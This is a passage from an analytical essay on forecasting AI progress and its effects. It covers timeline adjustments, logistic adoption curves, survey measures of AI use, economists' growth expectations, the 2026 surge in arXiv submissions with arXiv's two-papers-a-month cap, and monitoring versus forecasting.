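If past errors were large but went in both directions, a forecaster should widen the range and keep the central estimate unchanged. The same applies if past errors leaned one way but whoever made the current forecast has already allowed for this.

A forecast may already include the correction a forecaster plans to make. On Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues recount. The crowd changed its date in response to faster progress, so moving 2033 earlier still because the date has come forward so much would count that progress twice.

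Forecasters can't estimate $b$ from changes of opinion either. AI researchers moved their date for machines outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047, and their date for the full automation of labour from 2164 to 2116. Both changes cut the waiting time, counted from 2022, by about a third. That would make $b$ about −0.42, but this number measures only how far the researchers changed their minds.

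This kind of adjustment may not work for some forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also describe a study of old predictions which suggested that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The data were limited, but if the pattern is real, $L$ contains little information and no multiplier will improve the forecast.

### A current forecast, adjusted

In November 2026 the members of the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The midpoint of that range is 50 per cent, which puts their median near the end of 2027, so $L$ is about 1.1 years. They had just moved their dates earlier because of evidence that AI was speeding up research, so $b$ should be 0.

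With $s = 0.7$, the range runs from spring 2027 to summer 2029. This is too narrow, because it leaves only a 10 per cent chance of a later date, even though the same project's two best-known forecasters had medians of mid-2029 and mid-2033 as recently as April. Proportional errors work badly for short forecasts of something nobody has built, because the formula gives a forecast of "about a year away" only a small margin of error. An illustrative $s$ of 1.2 gives a range from February 2027 to about the end of 2031, which seems more reasonable.

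Their forecast assumes no large deliberate slowdown. A reader who thinks there is, for example, a 25 per cent chance of such a slowdown lasting past 2031 should cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2031 from 90 to about 68 per cent.

A small pilot survey suggests which evidence would justify changing $L$ itself. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median was 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. When participants supposed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent, which removed most of the disagreement. Supposing a superhuman score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference, since many already expected one by 2027. A survey of 18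 people is only suggestive, but it gives forecasters a reason to watch month-long projects more closely than scores on shorter tests.

Forecasters also need to say which date they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The researchers' dates of 2047 and 2116 are 69 years apart partly for this reason, though the wording of such questions also strongly affects the answers.

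### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Differentiating the logistic curve, $N(t) = K/(1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)})$, gives the growth rate of adoption at any moment:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

The saturation level $K$ affects growth only through the fraction $N/K$. When 2 per cent of the eventual users have joined, growth is 2 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling, so a user base that would otherwise grow by 50 per cent a year grows by about 49 per cent. A price cut, a recession or an ordinary counting error can easily hide a difference that small.

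For example, suppose an analyst at the end of 1993 knew that the United States had 1.2 million mobile phone subscribers in 1987 and 16.0 million in 1993. A curve with a ceiling of 50 million passes exactly through both points if $r = 0.49$ and the midpoint is in the middle of 1995. So does a curve with a ceiling of 300 million, if $r = 0.44$ and the midpoint is in the middle of 2000. Both ceilings are illustrative.

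| End of year | Actual (millions) | Ceiling of 50 million | Ceiling of 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1989 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 1993 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1998 | 69.2 | 42 | 101 |
| 2000 | 109.5 | 47 | 165 |
| 2004 | 182 | 49 | 263 |

In 1989 the two curves are only about 200,000 subscribers apart, and the one with the lower ceiling fits slightly better. By 2000 they differ by a factor of 3.5. The lower ceiling was far too low, since the market passed 50 million within four years, but the curve with the higher ceiling would also have misled a planner because it predicted too many customers too soon.

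Figures for AI have the same problem even though adoption is much further along. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports the share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for their jobs. The share was 33.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, dipped to 31.0 per cent, and then rose every quarter to 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Logistic curves with illustrative ceilings of 60 and 95 per cent both fit the eight figures, with typical errors of 1.6 and 1.4 percentage points. The curves give 44.4 and 44.6 per cent for the latest quarter but 58 and 75 per cent for the middle of 2030, and we can't tell from the data so far which is closer.

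### Price, users and rules

An analyst who can't measure the ceiling on adoption can still check which prices, users and rules a forecast of it assumes will stay the same. The low forecasts for mobile phones wrongly assumed that phones would stay expensive, that only people with cars would buy them, and that the supply of radio channels would stay fixed.

Price may matter less for AI in business than it did for phone calls. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied companies that connect their own software to Anthropic's models and pay for each use. The tasks they used the models for most tended to cost more than less common ones, and their overall usage seemed only weakly sensitive to price. A forecaster should therefore check first which AI abilities the forecast assumes will stay the same. However, the companies in this sample had already decided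 to pay, so they provide little evidence about companies that found AI too expensive.

The choice of user group could produce a larger error. Appel and colleagues found that people in Singapore used Anthropic's Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, while the figures for India and Nigeria were 0.27 and 0.2. These figures cover only one product in 2025, but a ceiling based on surveys in rich countries leaves out most of the people who might one day use AI, just as the American phone forecasts left out most future phone users.

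Rules include laws, employers' policies and the wording of a survey. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of US Census Bureau survey data, with a title saying that AI adoption at large companies was trending down. The share of these companies using AI had slipped from about 14 to 12 per cent, which could have been mistaken for saturation. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later. By then the Bureau had stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and begun asking about its use in any business function. Under the new question, the share of companies with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October. The two series aren't comparable, because the new wording accounts for part of the increase from 12 to 40 per cent, but it doesn't account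 for the rise during 2026. Later figures may not be comparable either, because since 19 October the form has asked about "Super Intelligence", in line with an executive order.

The ceiling can move even when the question is fixed. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model technologies that each grow logistically towards a ceiling, which rises as related technologies develop. The model is theoretical and they did not test it as a forecasting method, but it describes what happened to phones, whose market grew as chips shrank and companies introduced prepaid billing.

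### What counts as using AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms and 41 per cent of American workers used AI at the end of 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries around the same time, put the share of firms at 69 per cent. A forecast of "AI adoption" could therefore be right on one of these measures and wrong by a factor of almost four on another. Part of the difference is that most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also finds that 18 per cent of firms use AI, but the share rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

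It helps to separate having tried AI, using it regularly, the share of work it touches, and how far firms have reorganised around it.

| What the measure counts (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
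| Share of all work hours that it assists | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of all work hours that it saves | 1.6% (2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Businesses that use AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

The 62 per cent figure comes from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and includes occasional users, so it is the closest to a count of people who have tried AI. The figures for regular use and working hours come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and workers estimated the time savings themselves. The level of regular use is uncertain, since *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that a study by Gallup and two partners found only 28 per cent of employees using AI at least weekly.

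Generative AI has spread to most occupations, but many workers use it little or not at all. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one in five workers used it in 80 per cent of occupations and for 40 per cent of job tasks. In most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half did. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

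Most firms have barely begun to reorganise around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, of the businesses that used AI around the start of 2026, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with tasks they already did. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that most people who use AI frequently told Gallup it had not changed how much they collaborate, although they spent less time searching and writing. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to have cut jobs because of it, while wider use by individual workers had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers allowed for those two factors.

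Firms' plans have been a good guide to AI use over short periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 per cent of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. Around the start of 2026, 22 per cent planned to be using it within six months, based on a broader survey question. A straight line between the Census figures for November and the following October suggests that actual use reached 22 per cent in about June. Because the plans cover only six months, they can't show where adoption will level off.

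### Predicting ownership without a growth curve

Forecasters may be able to estimate a technology's ceiling from its qualities, even if they can't from its early growth. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 65 consumer technologies released between 2002 and 2018. In 2022, the researchers asked 678 American adults which ones their households owned. The same people rated the technologies they knew for usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and how far other people approve of using them. The researchers then predicted each technology's ownership from its ratings and age, using a formula fitted to the other 64.

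| Basis of the prediction | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other technologies | 15.1 |
| Age of the technology | 14.4 |
| Age and people's ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and ratings by GPT-5.5 | 7.5 |
| Age and ratings by Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1 |

Ease of use carried the most weight, which is encouraging for products that people operate by typing or talking. The people's ratings cut the error by 17 per cent, a modest but probably real gain. The language models' ratings did much better, but the models made them in 2026, when their training data already showed which of these products had caught on. Vartanova and colleagues found no sign of hindsight when they compared older and newer versions of each model on 16 recent products. They could not run that check on the 65 technologies, so the models' advantage may still be partly hindsight.

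The ratings did not help predict how ownership changed over time. Between 2022 and 2025, ownership changed by about 3 percentage points on average. A formula that used only a product's age and its 2022 ownership missed the change by 2.56 points, and adding the ratings left the error between 2.55 and 2.61. Three years may be too short for a fair test, since ownership of few of the products changed much.

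The researchers have published predictions of 2027 ownership for eleven new products, which will allow a real test of the method. Using Opus's ratings, they predict ownership of 1.0 per cent for the 1X Neo, a humanoid home robot, and 4.2 per cent for a countertop cooking robot. Using GPT-5.5's ratings, they predict 0.4 and 4.0 per cent. Until the 2027 figures are available, the method is reasonable for ranking products before launch but untested for forecasting sales.

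### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. They treated what AI will be able to do and how that will affect the economy as separate questions, and described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

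The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61.4 per cent. Yet the median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5 per cent. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Experts as a whole attributed about half of such a fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

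Economists gave several reasons for forecasting growth close to the trend, including slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of general-purpose technologies. These are good reasons to expect little extra growth in the slow scenario. They would have to hold growth back much more in the rapid scenario, where machines can do most jobs as cheaply and reliably as people, but economists still expect growth to rise by only one percentage point. That forecast depends heavily on firms and governments being slow to use the AI available to them. It could be right, because the scenario describes what AI can do, and the organisers told respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use.

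Estimates from economic models vary even more than the survey responses. Karger and colleagues cite estimates that AI will add from less than 0.04 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as well as models in which growth keeps accelerating because AI also automates research. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points, one of the lowest, rests on his finding that most of the tasks AI can affect are either of low value or ones it can't yet do reliably. Forecasters of economic growth should therefore spend less time predicting AI's test scores next year and more time estimating how much useful work firms will hand over to AI.

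### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The delays economists rely on come from technologies that could not help anyone install them. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may be able to rewrite a company's software, organise its records and train its staff. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that skilled workers used to work out how to apply each new technology, whereas AI might now work out how to apply itself. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point and add that software companies can distribute a new product almost instantly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

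But much of the delay had legal, strategic or organisational causes rather than technical ones. A company can build a system and still not release it for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Where the law requires a licensed doctor or engineer to approve a decision, a more capable system does not remove the requirement. Liability may take even longer to settle, because insurers and courts learn who should pay for an agent's expensive mistakes from claims and cases that take years. Organisations cause delays too. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks depend on giving a model the right information, which many firms could supply only after costly changes to their data and organisation.

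How much agents can help depends on how much of the delay they can affect. If adoption would normally take $T$ years and agents make a fraction $f$ of that work $k$ times faster, the new delay is

$$T' = (1 - f)\,T + \frac{fT}{k}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $T$ is 10 years, $f$ is 0.4 and $k$ is 10. The delay falls to 6.4 years, and even infinitely fast agents could not bring it below 6. If $f$ is 0.8, the delay falls to 2.8 years. People who expect AI to transform the economy quickly are in effect assuming that $f$ is high. Their best argument is that new firms can build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from old firms that are slow to reorganise. This argument is stronger in software and marketing than in medicine or banking, where new firms need the same licences as old ones.

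If agents were already removing these delays, each user should be handing over much more work. From late 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, AI-assisted hours rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of all work hours, but about three-quarters of that growth came from an increase in the number of users. Among people who had used AI in a given week, the assisted share of work hours rose only from about 15 to 16 per cent. A survey of workers may miss the most important change, though, because it cannot count work that software does with no worker involved. In 2025, businesses handed whole tasks to the model in 77 per cent of the use that Appel and colleagues studied.

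## How to forecast AI's social effects

We could forecast perfectly how many people will use AI and still not know what their use will change. Effects were harder to predict in the old American forecasts that Wise studied, and there are good reasons to expect the same with AI.

An AI system's test scores depend mostly on the work of a few AI companies, while its effect on hiring depends on thousands of employers and on how students, universities and rival firms respond to them. That effect may also depend on other technologies, as the boom in parcels depended on card payments and automated warehouses. If an effect does enough harm, people will probably act against it, as engineers did when they built spam filters. A well-founded warning can therefore turn out wrong partly because it prompted people to prevent the harm.

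Each step from an AI ability to its social effect also adds uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that AI will be able to do a task, 70 per cent sure that most firms will then use it, and 50 per cent sure that this will reduce hiring. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32 per cent. If each estimate could be ten points too high or too low, the combined chance could be anywhere from 19 to 48 per cent.

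### Horses, housework and radio

An old technology can keep growing alongside a new one, though forecasters often assume the new one will replace it. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recalls in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that both supporters and opponents of the railways expected them to replace horses. But the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. Trains moved goods cheaply between stations, but only horses could get the goods to the station, and the railways used horses to move wagons around their yards.

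The arithmetic is simple. If $V$ is the total amount of work and $s$ is the share that still needs the old technology, the use of the old technology is

$$U = sV$$

If railways had cut horses' share of haulage from 100 to 40 per cent while total haulage quadrupled, horses would have had 60 per cent more work than before.

Odlyzko makes the same point about telecommuting. He calls predictions that better communications would reduce travel "consistently wrong for about two centuries". The pandemic later tested this claim severely. Americans worked from home several times as often in 2023 as in 2019 but drove about as many miles, which supports him. The evidence against him is that public transport had not regained all its passengers. Horses did eventually disappear, because cars could make the short trips that trains could not. A forecaster should ask whether the new technology does the whole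 job or leaves a part that people will need more of.

A second common mistake is to assume that people's behaviour won't change. Thomas Edison predicted in 1912 that electricity would let the housewife give less attention to her home. The sociologist Joann Vanek later found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Machines made each load of washing easier, but families changed their clothes more often, expected cleaner houses and sent less washing out to laundries. The women without paid jobs in the 1960s were a smaller and perhaps different group, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it doesn't show the saving Edison expected.

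Forecasters also tend to extrapolate only from a technology's first use. Guglielmo Marconi sold radio as a telegraph without wires, mainly to ships and navies, and the fact that strangers could listen in seemed a serious flaw. Broadcasters built a business on it from 1920, and by 1930 about 40 per cent of American homes had a radio. A forecast based on the number of ships would have missed nearly all of this market. Odlyzko thinks people use most technologies very differently from how their inventors intended.

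### A procedure

These mistakes suggest a list of steps for forecasting an effect:

1. Ask what the technology makes cheap, in money, time or effort.
2. Ask who will behave differently once it is cheap, including people who never did it before.
3. Ask what will become scarce as a result.
4. Ask who will respond to the scarcity, and with what rule, price or invention.
5. Write each effect as something that people can observe, with a source, a number and a date.
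6. Keep back some probability for effects that are not on the list.
7. Set dates for checking the indicators and revising the list.

Forecasters who ask what becomes cheap look beyond the first product to what else people might do with it. Asking what becomes scarce helps them avoid assuming that older ways of doing things will vanish. When railways arrived, for example, demand for horses near stations rose.

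The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains a good example of an observable indicator. In May and June 2026 its panel forecast the cybercrime losses that people would report to the FBI in 2031. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Anyone will be able to look up the figure, and because there is a forecast for each rate of progress, readers can tell a mistake about AI's abilities from a mistake about crime. But reported losses also depend on how many victims file reports.

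Another question in the survey shows how much wording matters. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all would have needed a broader question.

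Forecasters can use old lists of predicted effects to decide how much probability to reserve for effects they haven't thought of. If, for example, the lists made in a similar technology's early years left out three of the ten effects that later mattered most, 30 per cent is a reasonable reserve when the question is which of AI's effects will matter most. Forecasters can't use the reserve to work out what to prepare for, but it keeps them from dividing all the probability among the effects that happened to come to mind.

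### The flood of research papers

arXiv is a free website where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before journals review them. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit as a stopgap and reported that arXiv had received 40,363 papers in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier. At the archive's long-run growth rate of 9 per cent a year, it would have received about 24,400. Even at the 16 per cent of recent years, it would have received about 27,700.

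Someone could have worked through most of the procedure in August 2024, when the company Sakana AI presented a system that ran its own experiments and wrote papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) gives the total costs for one set of tests, which work out at between about 40 cents and $19 per finished paper. The papers were not very good, and the system's makers advised people to treat them as hints rather than take their science at face value, but it was clear that producing research papers was becoming cheap.

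It was harder to see who would change their behaviour. One might expect a few people to post enormous numbers of papers, and some did. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that they were a small part of the increase in mathematics, where it was largest. The number of papers equals the number of authors, times the average number of papers per author, divided by the average number of authors per paper:

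$$P = \frac{A\,\bar{n}}{\bar{a}}$$

The table applies this to mathematics papers that were not also listed under computer science. The last column divides up the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 | |
| Different authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

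Many more people were writing papers, and more of them were working alone. Single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70 per cent between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. In quantitative biology, they rose by 44 per cent even though the total number of papers fell.

A forecaster relying on adoption surveys would have expected the increase in the wrong field. In the one survey Contaldi could find, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding tool. The increase was greatest in fields where people can do all their work at a desk. Growth in theoretical particle physics rose from 4 to 22 per cent a year, while growth in experimental particle physics fell from 14 to 11 per cent. AI is the most likely cause, given this pattern and a break in the trend just after companies released AI agents that could work for long periods. Contaldi's own paper adds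 a little evidence, since he produced a full draft with an AI agent in under four hours and thinks the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

The people who check papers ran short of time. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers. Journals had the same trouble earlier. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after the release of ChatGPT. AI had sped up writing papers but not reviewing them, so reviewers had more to do, like the horses at the station. That may not last, since AI can also review papers. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for a big machine learning conference in late 2025.

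arXiv responded in stages. It had already restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, and according to The Decoder it warned that it might extend this to other fields. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors who posted unchecked AI output such as invented references, though research integrity experts doubted that it could enforce them, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. Then came the limit of two papers a month. It didn't reduce the total, since arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Contaldi had expected only a modest effect. The limit could only have blocked papers with at least one author who had three or more that month, and these made up less than a quarter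 of September's mathematics papers.

### Who saw it coming

Quite a few people forecast the flood in general terms. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Bergman's *The AI content flood* predicted that AI-written material would flood the internet. The makers of the AI Scientist warned in 2024 that systems like theirs could overwhelm peer review, and the OECD's *Autonomous AI Scientist Raises Scientific Integrity Concerns* (2024) recorded similar warnings from experts. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) simulated the effects on academic publishing and cited a 2024 warning of a "capacity crisis". These forecasters got the direction right, and mostly the mechanism too, but few of their predictions were precise enough to score.

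People had forecast the number of arXiv papers, but only over short periods when the trend was steady. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) reports that its crowd expected 10,793 AI papers in the third quarter of 2020, and there were 10,808. On a Metaculus question by Tamay (2019), the crowd expected 27,400 papers for 2019, and there were 27,050, though the question stayed open until ten months of the year had passed. Neither result shows that a crowd could have foreseen the break in the trend in 2026.

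The mathematical physicist Peter Woit came closest to a checkable forecast. He had been speculating about what would happen when AI agents could write passable papers in theoretical particle physics. In early 2026 he searched arXiv and found 1,137 papers in that field for January, up from 659 a year before. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) includes his correction that he had counted papers by the date of their latest revision, which inflates the totals for recent months. By the date of first submission, the increase was only from 544 to 617, or 13 per cent. Woit judged this to be two or three standard deviations above normal and wrote that, if the effect was real, it should reach five standard deviations by the end of the year.

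On Contaldi's slightly different measure, the number of theoretical particle physics papers was already 8.3 standard errors above its trend for the ten months to September. That excess was only about 15 per cent, though. The flood of papers came in mathematics, where Woit had thought that AI agents were sometimes useful but could not yet complete a publishable piece of work alone. He also expected mediocre papers. Contaldi leaves it to mathematicians to judge how much the new papers add, and some may add a lot now that AI can prove hard theorems.

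This record is better than the one for internet advertising or the parcel boom, though it is hard to find anyone who forecast a monthly limit on authors. The flood is also an example picked because it happened. A fair count would include failed warnings, such as the one about AI propaganda in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

### Junior hiring and AI companions

We don't yet know whether AI will shut beginners out of office jobs. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The share was 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7 per cent. The median expert expected it to stay close to that level, reaching 7.8 per cent in 2040, while superforecasters expected 10 per cent by then.

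A share that halved in about two years is unlikely to stay flat for the next fifteen. The median forecast may hide a split between experts who expect a collapse and those who expect a recovery, and the procedure helps show what each group would have to believe.

AI lowers the cost of the routine work that firms give to beginners. One panellist expected companies to combine AI tools with contractors and shift their staff towards the middle ranks, while others blamed the economy rather than AI. Students may react by choosing other careers, and small firms may hire beginners who can do more with AI's help. After perhaps five or ten years, experienced staff become scarce, because they can only come from trained beginners. Companies would then have to pay more for experience or start training again. That is a reason to prefer the superforecasters' higher figure, unless AI can also do experienced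 workers' jobs by then.

This indicator can mislead, because beginners' share of hires can rise without any more beginners getting jobs. If companies hire 7 beginners and 93 others, the share is 7 per cent. If they then hire 7 beginners and only 47 others, it rises to 13 per cent. A forecaster should therefore also track the number of beginners hired. Contaldi cites another useful measure, a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to older workers in the same jobs. That comparison rules out a slump that hits everyone in an occupation equally as the cause, but not an ordinary downturn, in which firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

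The probabilities below are illustrative, but they show what a complete forecast for 2030 might look like.

| Beginners' share of hires | Probability | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 25% | AI does beginners' work and firms do not yet lack experienced staff |
| 4 to 10% | 40% | The effects roughly cancel out |
| Above 10% | 25% | Firms run short of experienced staff, or hiring recovers generally |
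| The figure no longer means much | 10% | An effect not on the list, such as companies hiring few employees of any kind |

The panel's question about 2026 will provide the first check. After that, a yearly review would be enough, with an extra one if AI becomes able to reliably complete month-long projects.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert expected 15 per cent of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6 per cent, and 30 per cent by 2040. These forecasts of adoption don't show whether people will see less of each other, which depends on whether AI replaces time with friends or time people would have spent alone. The hours Americans spend with friends, which the government's time-use survey records, would be a better indicator of this effect.

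### Forecasting or monitoring

Some people think it is a mistake to rely on such forecasts at all. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. He concluded that people should choose technologies and policies that they can cheaply reverse, and watch for signs of harm.

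arXiv's experience partly supports this view. Its managers did not need a forecast to see the monthly totals rising, and they can drop the limit whenever they like. But monitoring didn't tell them whom to limit. The rule restrains people who post many papers, and most of the growth in mathematics came from people who post one or two. A reversible rule also has costs while it lasts. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have instead of on how much science people are doing.

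Monitoring also requires records that start early enough. Contaldi could find the break in the trend because arXiv's monthly figures go back to 1991. Most of AI's possible effects have no such record, and a rough list of those effects is the best guide to which records to start now.

A forecast can be quite inaccurate and still be useful for this. If preparing for an effect costs $c$ and being prepared would avoid damage of $d$, preparation is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of the effect is high enough:

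$$p > \frac{c}{d}$$

If preparing costs a tenth as much as the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that damage is above 10 per cent. A forecaster who gives 30 per cent when the right figure is 15 is wrong by a factor of two but is still right to advise preparing. A forecast that inaccurate would be no help if the right figure were close to 10 per cent, and there would be no forecast if nobody had thought of the effect.

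Collingridge's advice works best where harm builds up slowly and people can undo it quickly. Rapid AI progress makes it less likely that harm will build up slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists disagreed about how dangerous AI is, but both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

The training of young scientists fails the second condition. Contaldi worries that established researchers may now be finishing alone the work they would once have shared with students. If so, the damage would take years to appear in the number of papers and would be hard to repair. Nobody can tell whether this is happening from arXiv's records, which don't include authors' career stage. Asking for it would take little effort, and a vague suspicion that students are losing out is reason enough to start.
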